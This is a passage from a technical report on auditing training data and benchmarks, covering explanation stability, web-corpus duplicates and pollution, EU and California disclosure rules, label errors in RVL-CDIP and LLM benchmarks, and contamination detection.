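An average also doesn't explain a particular model's decision. A rejected applicant may want to know why the bank's model rejected her, and 25 other models can't establish that. When the particular model matters, Caraker and colleagues suggest giving its explanation alongside the average, with a warning about instability. If income and the ratio of debt to income keep swapping ranks, for example, a lender could name them jointly as the main reasons.

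#### What the Z-test measures

To decide which features to rank and which to treat as tied, Caraker and colleagues use a Z-test:

Z = average gap between the two features ÷ (standard deviation of the gap ÷ √M),

where M is the number of models. They regard a pair as stable if Z is at least 1.96.

Suppose the average gap between two features' SHAP values is 0.02 across 25 models, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Then Z = 0.02 ÷ (0.05 ÷ √25) = 2.0, and the pair passes. But if the gaps follow a normal distribution, the chance that a single retraining reverses the order is Φ(−0.02 ÷ 0.05) = Φ(−0.4), or about 34%, where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. Two retrained models would put the two features in opposite orders about 45% of the time.

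Averaging reduces the chance of a reversal:

| Models in the average | Chance that the average reverses the order |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34% |
| 5 | 19% |
| 17 | 5% |
| 25 | 2% |

Caraker and colleagues write that a pair with Z of at least 1.96 has a flip rate of no more than about 2.5%. That is roughly right for an average of all M models, but their formula gives a much higher flip rate for a single model. The test checks whether the average gap differs from zero, and with enough models almost any gap will pass. With 100 models, a gap of 0.01 would also give a Z of 2.0, although a single retraining would reverse the order 42% of the time.

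An auditor should therefore report the gap divided by its standard deviation, without multiplying by √M, or simply the flip rate. A value of 1.64 corresponds to a 5% chance that one retraining reverses the order. If the value is lower, the number of models to average for the same 5% chance is

M = 2.71 × standard deviation² ÷ gap².

In the example, this gives 2.71 × 0.0025 ÷ 0.0004, which rounds up to 17 models. The estimate is uncertain because the 95% interval for the average gap runs from almost 0 to 0.04. If the true gap were 0.01, the auditor would need 68 models.

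### Whether correlation and imbalance can replace the test

The evidence suggests that correlation and class balance can't reliably predict unstable explanations. If they could, an audit would take less work, because both can be measured without a model.

Two highly correlated features can still have a stable ranking if one matters clearly more than the other. In the Breast Cancer dataset, "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98 and a flip rate of 48%. Two other measurements, one of which matters clearly more, have a correlation of 0.82 and a flip rate of only 2%. Caraker and colleagues also tested a table of 32,581 loans in which borrowers' age and the length of their credit history have a correlation of 0.86. Age contributed about three times as much to the predictions as credit history length, and no correlated pair was unstable.

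Uncorrelated features can also have unstable rankings. In a test on simulated time series, pairs of features from the same series had an average flip rate of 9%, while pairs from different groups of series had a rate of 14%. Two unrelated features can change places if they are about equally important, and an auditor who tested only correlated pairs would miss these flips.

In simulations of credit decisions, correlation between features was not enough to predict whether explanations would change from one model to another. In one simulation, 20% of the reasons for rejection changed between models at a correlation of 0.3, none at 0.5 to 0.7, and 28% at 0.9. Caraker and colleagues attribute this to the gap in importance between the features, which at moderate correlations was large enough to keep their ranking the same. In another of their simulations, also at a correlation of 0.7 but with five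 related kinds of income, 43.2% of rejected applicants would have received a different main reason from at least one of 25 models.

#### The imbalance experiment

The evidence on class imbalance comes from one simulation by Caraker and colleagues. They created ten features in two groups of five, with a correlation of 0.8 within each group, which gives 20 correlated pairs. They trained 30 models at each level of imbalance.

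| Class ratio | Unstable pairs | Highest flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 7 of 20 | 0.480 |
| 1:3 | 19 of 20 | 0.517 |
| 1:5 | 20 of 20 | 0.517 |
| 1:10 | 20 of 20 | 0.517 |
| 1:20 | 20 of 20 | 0.517 |

The paper defines the flip rate as the share of model pairs that disagree. With 30 models, its maximum is 0.517, which occurs when they split evenly. At least one pair of features had reached an even split by a class ratio of 1:3, so the highest rate couldn't rise any further. Even with balanced classes, the models split 19 to 11 on the worst feature pair. The number of unstable feature pairs is more informative, and it rose from 7 to 20. However, if the usual 10% limit applied, two dissenting models out of 30 were enough to make a feature pair count as unstable, so the table doesn't show how severe the typical case was.

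A plausible explanation is that a rare class gives the algorithm less information for choosing between similar features. If the total number of examples stayed the same, though, a higher ratio also meant fewer rare cases, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of having fewer rare cases. In a similar simulation with a correlation of 0.9, randomly removing 10% of the values raised the number of unstable pairs from 12 to 20, which suggests that a general loss of information may be responsible.

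The results also don't transfer directly to real data. At a class ratio of 1:3, 19 of the 20 simulated pairs were unstable. Adult has about the same ratio, but only 11% of its pairs were unstable. Most of Adult's features are much less strongly related than the simulated ones. An auditor could treat imbalance as a reason to test explanations, but not as a measure of how unstable they are.

For most tabular datasets, the direct test is fast enough that auditors don't need a substitute. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on 500 features and tested the rankings in under two and a half minutes on a single processor core. Their quicker check, which compares how often a single model's trees split on each feature, found only 27% of the unstable pairs in the Breast Cancer dataset. KernelSHAP can be far slower. In one of Hwang and colleagues' set-ups, each run took about 24 hours on a graphics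 processor, with explanations for 9,000 borrowers, so an auditor would have to use a smaller sample.

### Whether the test belongs in a dataset audit

Explanation stability depends on both the dataset and the training procedure. On the Breast Cancer dataset, Caraker and colleagues found 37% of feature pairs unstable with XGBoost and 87% with neural networks. A provider could therefore rightly object that a poor result for an auditor's XGBoost models is little evidence about its own neural network. A good result would not show that the network's explanations are stable, either.

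The test is still arguably worth including. The test for proxies also needs a reference model, yet it is useful in an audit. Data problems such as near-duplicate columns can directly cause unstable rankings, and the developer can address them before building the final system. A fixed reference procedure would also let an auditor compare two versions of a dataset, for example before and after someone removes a redundant column.

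The audit should state the result as, for example, "10 of 91 feature pairs were unstable with this version of Adult, these settings and these 30 seeds". It should list the pairs, their flip rates and the number of models on each side. If the system will give people reasons for decisions, the provider should repeat the test with its own training procedure and explainer, for individual predictions as well as the overall ranking. If nobody will use feature attributions to explain the system, the test is probably not worth requiring.

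## Auditing text, images and web-scale training data

Most of the diagnostics so far assume a table in which each column has a fixed meaning. Images and text have no such columns. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, but the number in a given position may describe sky in one photo and skin in the next. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated in almost any photo, so a correlation table would reveal little about the dataset. Similarly, the tenth word of one web page has no particular relation to the tenth word of another.

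Web text also has no single label. A language model learns to predict the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word, so in a sense every token is a label. An auditor could count how often each token appears, but it makes little sense to call a common word like "the" over-represented.

### Attributes in place of columns

Auditors can get around this by building a table with one row per image or document and a column for each recorded fact about it, such as its source, its language, its date, the device that produced it or the group of people it depicts. G-AUDIT uses attributes like these to look for shortcuts. Auditors can then run the earlier checks for missing values, balance and correlation on the table.

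Suppose a developer has 2,000 workplace photos for training a safety-helmet detector, half of which show a helmet. A fixed camera took 900 of the photos with helmets and 100 of those without, and phones took the rest. Cramér's V between camera type and label is 0.8, and a model that recognised only the camera type would be right 90% of the time. Statistics on individual pixels would not make this association obvious.

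For text, an auditor can also treat words as attributes and measure how strongly each one is associated with each label. *idSCD* (Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained classifier to build a table of these associations, with a row for each keyword and a column for each label. Each entry compares the classifier's internal representation of the keyword with its representation of the label. A simpler method, which needs no model, is to count how often each word appears under each label.

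Attributes can be wrong, especially if software assigned them. English usually accounts for nearly half of each monthly release of Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 300 billion web pages, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Suppose a corpus of a billion pages has 500 million in English and 10,000 in a small language. If a language detector mislabels 0.01% of the English pages as the small language, it adds 50,000 English pages to that language's collection, making it 83% English. An auditor should therefore check a sample from each language by hand. For photos of people, an annotator can record only how old someone looks, which may differ from their actual age.

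### Near-duplicates

On the web, the same article often appears with different menus, adverts and dates. To find such copies, auditors can compare overlapping sequences of words, often five at a time:

similarity = sequences found in both documents ÷ sequences found in either.

If someone copies a page of 1,004 words and changes one word in the middle, each version has 1,000 five-word sequences. The two versions share 995 of their 1,005 distinct sequences, a similarity of 99%. The same change to a 14-word caption leaves 5 shared sequences out of 15, a similarity of 33%. A threshold that works for articles can therefore miss nearly identical captions, so an audit should report duplicates separately for short and long texts.

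Comparing every pair of documents is impractical. C4, a cleaned web corpus, has about 365 million documents and so about 67 quadrillion pairs. *MinHash* reduces the work. It uses a function that turns each word sequence into a random-looking number, and keeps the smallest number for each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their similarity. An auditor might repeat this with 112 functions, arrange the results in 14 groups of 8, and compare two documents only if they match on a whole group. For documents with similarity s,

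chance of being compared = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

With these settings, the probability of flagging two documents as duplicates is 5% if they are 50% similar, 77% if they are 75% similar, and almost 100% if they are 90% similar. The detection settings therefore affect the duplicate rate, and an audit has to state them.

To find copied images, an auditor can shrink each image to a small grid and record which squares are brighter than average. Resized copies have almost the same pattern, but cropped ones may not. Comparing a neural network's representations of the images finds more of the cropped copies, though it also tends to match different photos of the same building.

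Duplicates are common in training data. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a 2024 analysis in which more than half of the documents in popular training mixtures had at least one duplicate. According to experiments cited in *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026), removing duplicates makes models less likely to repeat training text word for word. But some repetition is deliberate, because developers may train on their best sources several times.

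To estimate the duplicate rate, an auditor has to draw a random sample and search the whole corpus for copies of each sampled document. Looking for copies only within a small sample would miss most of them. If every document in the corpus appeared exactly twice, a 1% sample would include the matching copy for only about 1% of its documents.

### Shares by language and source

A corpus report should give the share of each language and of the largest websites, but the result depends on what the auditor counts. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026), which audits six training corpora for a single attribute, American English, gives these sizes for two of them:

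| Corpus | Documents | Tokens | Tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus (novels) | 74 million | 1.28 billion | 17 |
| Wikipedia | 6.4 million | 4.3 billion | 672 |

The "documents" in this copy of BookCorpus are evidently about the length of a sentence. If a developer combined the two corpora, novels would make up 92% of the documents but only 23% of the tokens. Tokens are usually the better unit for a language model, since the model learns from each one, but an audit could easily report both.

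A source's share of the corpus can also differ from its share of training. If a source supplies 2% of the tokens in the corpus and the developer uses it five times while using everything else once, it supplies about 9% of the tokens used in training. An auditor therefore needs to know how many times the developer used each source, as well as having the files.

A dataset can include many languages but have only a narrow range of text in some of them. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a web dataset with 1,868 combinations of language and script. It reports that in 70% of these combinations, more than half of the documents came from Bible or Wikipedia sites, mostly Bible sites. ETSI's coverage formula would count each of these languages as present. A model trained on this data might learn a language mainly from scripture, and a developer who wanted it to answer medical questions in that language would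 need to know this.

### Estimating rare content from a sample

Nobody can read a web corpus, but a random sample can show how common a type of content is. Suppose an auditor reads 3,000 random documents and finds no medical records. If the true share were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so 0.1% is the 95% upper bound. The shortcut is the *rule of three*:

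upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ number of documents checked.

In a corpus the size of C4, an upper bound of 0.1% still allows up to 365,000 medical records. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would have to check 3 million documents without finding a medical record.

The rule also assumes that the auditor recognises every case. If reviewers or software catch only 80% of cases, the bound rises to 0.1% ÷ 0.8, or 0.125%. The bound applies only to the population sampled. A sample of 3,000 documents from a whole corpus would include about three in a language with a 0.1% share, so the auditor would learn almost nothing about that language. The documents must also come from all over the corpus. Three thousand consecutive pages from a few websites contain much less information, because pages on the same site resemble each other.

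If the auditor finds some cases, they can use an ordinary confidence interval instead of the rule. Three medical records in 3,000 documents would give an estimate of 0.1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.02% to 0.29%.

### Large audits of training data

The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group, helped to establish large audits of AI training data. In 2023 it traced more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them. Its 2024 paper *Consent in Crisis* covered 14,000 web domains and found that, within a year, new restrictions had barred AI crawlers from at least 5% of all tokens in C4 and at least 28% of tokens from its most important, actively maintained sources. A later audit of nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets found that fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the source content in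 widely used datasets carried non-commercial restrictions. An auditor who recorded only the dataset's licence would miss most of these restrictions.

Sampling can also reveal what is in the text. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, examined 11 open Chinese corpora for spam and other unwanted content. Their method has four steps:

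1. Take a small sample of documents in one pass through the corpus.
2. Run an algorithm that starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbours. Phrases that occur often, such as advertising slogans, become single tokens.
3. Search the web for each token, and have a language model use the results to label it as normal or as one of five kinds of "pollution": adult content, gambling, gaming, online video, and anomalous text.
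4. Add up how often the tokens in each category occur.

Zhang and colleagues compared samples with a full scan. A sample of 0.25% of the documents gave category shares that were off by an average of 4.25% in relative terms, so a share of 20% would typically be wrong by less than one percentage point. Auditing the sample was 148 times faster than the full scan and used about a thirty-sixth of the memory. But the sample contained only 77% of the tokens from the full scan, so sampling is better for estimating shares than for listing every unwanted phrase.

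Pollution was 83.4% in the Chinese part of OSCAR (mostly adult content) and 25.4% in the Chinese part of mC4 (mostly gambling). Five corpora that had been selected more carefully were all below 1%. However, the language model mislabelled about 2.7% of tokens in a test, so small differences among those five may not be real.

The percentages are shares of tokens, not documents. Zhang and colleagues counted only tokens with at least three Chinese characters, and most ordinary Chinese words are shorter, so the measure gives a lot of weight to repeated slogans. Their categories are also broad enough to count "watch online" and the name of a popular mobile game as pollution. The 83.4% figure is good evidence that OSCAR needs cleaning, but not that five in six of its Chinese pages are harmful.

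They also audited one Chinese snapshot of Common Crawl for each year from 2021 to 2026. Pollution was 35% in 2021, 63% in 2023, 35% in 2024 and 80% in 2026. With a single snapshot per year, it is hard to separate a trend from differences between monthly crawls. But the swings are large enough that a developer should not assume last year's audit applies to this year's download.

### What developers must disclose

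#### The EU's public summary

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Under Article 53(1)(d), their providers must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, using a compulsory template. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. For large companies, the maximum fine is the same as for high-risk systems.

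The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires few statistics. The table compares its requirements with the answers in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Information | EU template | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three size bands | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Large public datasets | Name and link for each | Common Crawl, with no link or version |
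| Websites crawled | Top 10% of domains by amount of content | Types of site, with no domain names |
| Languages | A description | "Strong English coverage" and "substantial representation" of EU languages |
| Mix of sources | Not required | Not given |
| Duplicates | Not required | Mentions removing them, but gives no rate |

The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so its largest corpus could be 10,000 times the size of its smallest. The Commission left out the exact mix of sources to protect trade secrets. The list of domains would be the most useful part for an auditor, who could visit the sites and estimate what they contain. But Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that it was unclear how to measure the amount of content and whether to rank domains separately for text, images and other types.

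Compliance began slowly. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. The first version of OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 is dated 30 July, three days before enforcement began. By early December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that the lab believed should have one.

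The lab grades the summaries for transparency and usefulness; the grades are the researchers' own judgements, not legal findings. Small European developers such as Pleias have the best grades, while no model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta has more than a C+ on either measure. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that none of the providers had named the specific websites they crawled. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

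#### California's AB 2013

Since 1 January 2026, California's law has required developers of generative AI available in the state to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the types of data, and whether the data include personal information or copyrighted work. The only statistic the law clearly requires is the number of data points, which developers may give in "general ranges", according to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*. The law firm Davis+Gilbert notes that the law sets no specific penalty.

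OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a few paragraphs long and covers all its systems together. It gives the amount of data as "trillions of tokens" of text, images, audio and video, with no breakdown. Anthropic and Google also published documents by the deadline. xAI sued to block the law. In March a judge refused to suspend it while the case proceeds, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The dispute had reached a federal appeals court by July, when the Knight Institute filed a brief in favour of disclosure.

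#### How far disclosure can replace an audit

Developers of open models don't usually report composition either. Islam and Zaman checked the documentation of 41 releases whose weights anyone can download. They judged that 37 reported the amount of data, but that only two adequately reported the mix of languages and only three the mix of subject areas or source types. None of the 14 releases with substantial access to training data and code adequately reported the mix of languages, though an auditor can often measure it directly in those cases.

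Newer releases did not reliably disclose more than older ones. Across 24 comparisons between consecutive releases in the same family, the disclosure score fell in 11 and rose in six. For example, Meta's first Llama report named its sources and gave their proportions, but its later reports had no equivalent breakdown.

Outsiders can't easily check a developer's account of what a closed model was trained on. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, explain that a model may have memorised a document without reproducing it, so failing to extract the document doesn't prove that it was absent from training. They also find a gap between what the laws require and what people need. An author who wants to know whether a developer used her book needs a way to search the training data, and a general description such as "books and web pages" won't tell her. Gobeajă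 and colleagues had some success detecting whether a developer had trained a text classifier on a particular dataset, but their method requires access to the model's internals and a second model trained on that dataset.

### Explanation tests for language models

The stability test for tabular models involves training dozens of models on the same data, which almost no auditor could afford to do for a large language model. But a language model can produce written reasons for its outputs, and an auditor can test whether those reasons match its behaviour.

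AlMarri and colleagues tried this in 2025 with four small open models and three financial tables, on bankruptcy, loan repayment and the expiry of professional licences. They turned each row into a list of feature names and values, and asked the model for a probability. They then used SHAP to estimate how each feature affected the answers. They called a feature's effect positive if higher values tended to raise the probability, negative if higher values tended to lower it, and neutral if the correlation was between −0.1 and 0.1. In separate prompts, they asked the model which of these effects each feature would have.

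The model's answer agreed with SHAP for an average of 25% to 57% of features, depending on the model and on whether the prompt also asked for a brief explanation. Random guessing among the three options would be right 33% of the time. The best model, Gemma-2-9B, matched SHAP on 27 of 47 features (95% interval roughly 43% to 70%). This is better than random guessing, but the model was wrong about many of the features that influenced its own predictions.

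The experiment's prompts asked about features in general rather than why the model had made a particular prediction, so they tested something slightly different from the reasons a rejected applicant would receive. SHAP's estimates were also approximate, because they used only four random orderings of the features. The 33% baseline may be too low, because a model that always answered "positive" would score higher if most effects were positive. AlMarri and colleagues recommend reporting a measure that corrects for this, such as kappa. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

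The amount of computation is another obstacle. Explaining one loan application took about 440 calls to the model, or 110,000 for a sample of 250. By the same formula, explaining one 1,000-word letter would take about 20,000 calls if each word were a feature. An auditor could reduce this by treating whole sentences or paragraphs as features, but the explanation would be less precise.

Some useful tests take much less work. An auditor can list an applicant's details in a different order and check whether the score or the stated reason changes. AlMarri and colleagues also suggest replacing feature names with neutral codes, since a model may treat anything called "profit" as favorable regardless of its effect on the predictions. If the main reason given is low income, the auditor can raise only the income and see whether the score changes. These tests examine the finished system and can't identify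 which training documents caused a problem, so they belong in an audit of the lender's system rather than of the web corpus used to train the model.

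## Auditing a benchmark before and after release

A regulator examines the data behind one system at a time and can order the provider to correct it. A benchmark maintainer publishes a dataset that hundreds of developers may use to rank their models, but has no power over those developers. They can keep using an old copy after a correction or switch to a benchmark that suits their models better. The maintainer fully controls the data until release. After that, a flaw in the test set affects every score published on the benchmark.

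### What the RVL-CDIP audit found

RVL-CDIP, the earlier example of duplicates and wrong labels, contains 400,000 scanned pages from tobacco companies' files that became public through US litigation. Models sort the pages into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. In their October 2026 audit, Larson and Leach surveyed 34 papers that reported results on this task and found that 23 used only RVL-CDIP for it. The best published accuracy was 98.8%.

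The dataset's creators never published definitions of the categories, so Larson and Leach read 1,000 training pages from each category and wrote their own. Seven student volunteers then spent about two years comparing all 400,000 pages with these definitions. The project lead re-examined every page they marked as wrong or doubtful. To measure the effect of each problem, Larson and Leach compared models' accuracy with and without it, retraining 13 models where necessary.

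| Problem | Extent | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 10.5% of labels | Correcting the training and test labels raised it by 2.7 to 4.5 points |
| Test pages with a near-copy in the training set | 35.2% of test pages | Removing these pages lowered it by 1.8 to 4.2 points |
| Codes that lawyers stamped on the pages | 92% of pages | Erasing the codes from test pages lowered it by 3.1 to 4.8 points for image models |
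| Narrow source | One industry, before 2006 | Image models were 16 to 28 points less accurate on documents from elsewhere |
| No text supplied with the images | All pages | Using different text-recognition software changed it by 4.1 to 8.3 points |

These effects are much larger than the differences between leading models. Successive versions of the document model LayoutLM differ by 0.2 to 0.8 points, so RVL-CDIP can't show which version is better.

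The top-scoring model has 98.8% accuracy, so it disagrees with the recorded label on only 1.2% of pages. If 10.5% of the labels are wrong, it must have reproduced at least 88% of the wrong ones. When Larson and Leach corrected only the test labels, the measured accuracy of one version of LayoutLM fell slightly. On the pages whose labels they had changed, it still predicted the old label 76% of the time.

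The stamped codes offered models a shortcut, because pages with neighbouring numbers often belong to the same category. A model given only the codes was 69% accurate, compared with about 6% for random guessing. Most of the control models, which had never been trained on RVL-CDIP, became slightly more accurate when the codes were erased. This suggests that erasing the codes did not make the pages harder to classify.

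Some of the problems cancelled out in the overall score. Fixing the problems with labels, copies and codes together raised the 13 models' accuracy by only 0.9 to 2.9 points. But on 1,002 mostly newer documents from other sources, correcting the training labels raised one model's accuracy from 83.7% to 97.2%. A maintainer who looked only at the benchmark's own test set would have missed most of that improvement.

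The 10.5% error rate depends on definitions that Larson and Leach wrote themselves. Letters had the highest error rate, 31%, and 84% of the relabeled letters became memos. A team that defined letters and memos differently would probably count fewer errors.

### Why quality work is cheaper before release

In an earlier sample of 16,000 training pages, the label error rate was 8.1%, excluding pages that fit more than one category. With the same exclusion, the rate in the full review was 9.0%. Checking the sample would have taken about a month at the volunteers' pace, compared with two years for the full review. The dataset's creators could therefore have learned with much less work that the labels needed improvement, and written definitions before anyone assigned more labels.

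Copies are also easier to handle during construction, when the creators can put all versions of a page in the same part of the dataset. Dividing RVL-CDIP again at random without first finding the copies would not help, because its validation set has almost the same share of copies as its test set.

Correcting a benchmark's labels after release also doesn't update results that have already been published. Of the 34 papers that Larson and Leach surveyed, only five came with a trained classifier from the developers, and unofficial copies exist for three more. Scoring the models from the other 26 against the corrected labels would require training them again. Developers could make this retraining unnecessary by publishing their model's prediction for every test item.

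Some harm from releasing a dataset is irreversible. Larson and Leach found sensitive personal data on 15,956 pages, including 2,342 US Social Security numbers. They released a version that replaced most of the real details with invented ones, but they can't recall copies already downloaded.

### An audit of seven educational datasets

Some audits take less than two years. In *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks*, Ma and Zhang (2026) applied four checks to seven public datasets, most of which record students' grades, dropout or engagement. The checks, which they ran in September 2026, take a computer only minutes per dataset.

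They randomly split each dataset 100 times, each time training a simple linear model on 80% of the rows and testing it on the rest. They also trained the model on all but one school or course and tested it on the one left out.

| Check | Question | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline gap | Does the model beat a guess of the average? | Yes, in at least 90% of the splits |
| Split instability | How much does the model's error vary between splits, compared with its average advantage over that guess? | Ratio below 1 |
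| Null separation | Does the model do better than it would with shuffled labels? | p below 0.05 in at least 80% of the splits tested |
| Metadata adequacy | Does the model work on a group that it has not seen? | It keeps at least half of its usual R² |

R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as accurate as always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

| Dataset | Rows | R², random splits | R², unseen groups | Checks passed |
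|---|---|---|---|---|
| OULAD | 32,593 | 0.471 | 0.410 | 4 |
| Dropout | 3,630 | 0.651 | 0.527 | 4 |
| xAPI-Edu | 480 | 0.614 | 0.484 | 4 |
| Entrance Exam | 666 | 0.438 | −0.060 | 3 |
| UCI Student | 649 | 0.242 | −0.097 | 3 |
| Higher Ed | 145 | 0.041 | −8.79 | 1 |
| MM-TBA | 186 | −0.067 | Not testable | 0 |

The fourth check caused the most failures. UCI Student covers only two schools, so a model must train on one and predict results at the other, which is a severe test. On Entrance Exam, a random forest kept an R² of 0.32 on unseen groups, so the failure was partly due to the linear model. MM-TBA, a dataset of lecture ratings, doesn't identify the teachers, so nobody can check whether a model trained on it works for new ones. Ma and Zhang count this as a failure, which seems sensible because otherwise a dataset could pass by leaving out the information needed to test it.

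The audit initially contained an error. The model had an R² of −2.03 on unseen groups in xAPI-Edu because its inputs included a column for each school subject. When Ma and Zhang left a subject out of training, its column was zero in every training row, so the model had no data from which to learn its weight. Without those columns, the dataset passed.

Ma and Zhang warn that nobody has calibrated their thresholds on a large collection of datasets. The choice of thresholds affects the result for Higher Ed, which would pass three checks instead of one if all the limits were 20% looser, and none if the limit on instability were 20% stricter. Their reason for the instability limit is also doubtful. They write that at a ratio of 1, a single split has roughly even odds of showing an improvement, but if the model's advantage followed a normal distribution, the chance would be about 84%. Higher Ed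 had a ratio of 0.90, and its model beat the baseline in 83% of splits.

### When wrong answers matter

If a benchmark has 1,000 questions and 5% of its recorded answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 95%, because the grader will mark 50 of its answers wrong. A model can score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the benchmark, so scores above about 95% no longer measure ability. The matching answers could come from luck, a common misconception, or training data that included the benchmark's answers.

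Near that ceiling, wrong answers in the answer key can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A is right on 941 of the 950 sound questions and matches 5 of the 50 wrong answers, for a score of 946. Model B is right on only 922 sound questions but matches 25 wrong answers, so it scores 947 and ranks first. At lower accuracies, the same errors do less harm. If two models were truly 60% and 70% accurate and matched none of the wrong answers, they would score 57% and 66.5%, which preserves the ranking and most of the gap.

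A small gap between two models' scores may be due to chance even when the benchmark's answer key has no errors. If two models score 90% and 91% on 1,000 questions, and only one of them is right on 60 of those questions, the 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.5 to 2.5 points. A one-point gap would be statistically significant only if the number of questions that just one model got right were about 20 or fewer.

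A maintainer can publish an estimate of a benchmark's ceiling, the score a perfect model would get given the errors in the labels. *TamilEOT* (2026) does this for a dataset that tests whether software can tell when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking. Based on one listener's check of 197 clips, it estimates that 97.1% of the test labels are right. The best model scored 86%, so wrong labels are not yet the main limit on its score.

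### Wrong answers in language-model benchmarks

Research on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photos, and other test sets showed years ago that correcting the labels could change which model came first. *Jais 3* (2026) cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, contain errors.

Recent audits find similar rates overall, but the rates vary widely between benchmarks. *Jais 3*, a report on an Arabic language model, describes an audit that removed 3,634 of 69,168 test items, or 5.3%. The share ranged from 0.6% on one benchmark to 18.2% on a medical one. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026) reports 221 errors in English questions from seven sources. It gives the rate as 5.1% of 4,308 questions, but the sources add up to 5,308 questions, so the rate is 4.2%. Web Questions accounts for 134 of the errors because many of its answers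 were out of date or had acceptable alternatives. The rate for the other six sources was 2.0%.

The way auditors choose items to check can bias the result. In the Arabic audit, reviewers looked only at questions where at least one strong model disagreed with the answer key. If the key was wrong but all the models agreed with it, the question stayed in the benchmark without review. The audit could therefore find errors that lowered a model's score but had little chance of finding those that raised every model's score. Reviewers could have estimated how many errors they missed by checking a random sample of the other questions.

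Using a model to check flagged examples adds another source of uncertainty. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of a test set in which people had chosen the better of two chatbot answers. The method flagged 450 of 8,552 pairs. One language model confirmed 191 errors, at least two of three models confirmed 118, and all three confirmed only 38. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an audit of image benchmarks, model judges missed almost all the errors that a human annotator found in ImageNet-A, a set of photos chosen because they are difficult for models to classify.

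Experts are slower but can check the judges. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports an automated audit of a test of medical calculations. One flagged answer may have confused haemoglobin with albumin, and another came from code that counted part of a coma score twice. Physicians agreed with the audit in all seven cases they reviewed at that stage, which is encouraging, but so small a sample is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 59%.

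*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that mistakes in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, had carried over into later benchmarks, sometimes in many variants of the same question. It also found questions with no single best answer, such as those with duplicate options. Such questions may be tolerable in training data, where the noise averages out, but they make poor test questions.

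### Contamination

*Contamination* means that test items, or close variants of them, were in a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. Language models are especially prone to contamination because they train on text from the web, where people post and discuss benchmarks. Other models have the problem too. In 22 of the 34 RVL-CDIP papers, developers pretrained their models on the tobacco archive that supplied the test pages, or on data derived from it.

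Auditors have several ways to look for contamination:

| Method | What the auditor does | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | Searches the training data for test items | The training data | Misses paraphrases and translations |
| Likelihood | Checks whether the model finds an item's exact wording unusually predictable | Probabilities for each token | The signal can be weak in modern models |
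| Rewording | Compares results on original and altered questions | The ability to run the model | The altered questions may be easier or harder |
| Recall | Asks the model to reproduce an item or its solution | The ability to run the model | A model may have learned an item without reciting it |

Tests for whether a model has already seen benchmark items have serious weaknesses in practice. *LastingBench* (2025) notes that direct text matching fails on paraphrased items. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) reports that likelihood scores for seen and unseen items can be hard to tell apart. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) points out that most models available only through an online interface don't provide the probabilities these scores require. It proposes asking for a solution in several separate sessions and treating near-identical answers as a sign that the model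 memorized it. But a problem with one obvious solution would also produce near-identical answers.

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested detection methods on 335 challenges, and the methods solved 201 (60%). None could reliably identify which part of a benchmark a developer had used for training. A maintainer could use such methods to look for suspicious cases, but not to certify that a model is clean. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that a clean result applies only to the past, since the next model may be trained on the test. It recommends recording the detector's false positives and the time between the benchmark's release and the model's training-data cutoff.

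#### SWE-bench Verified

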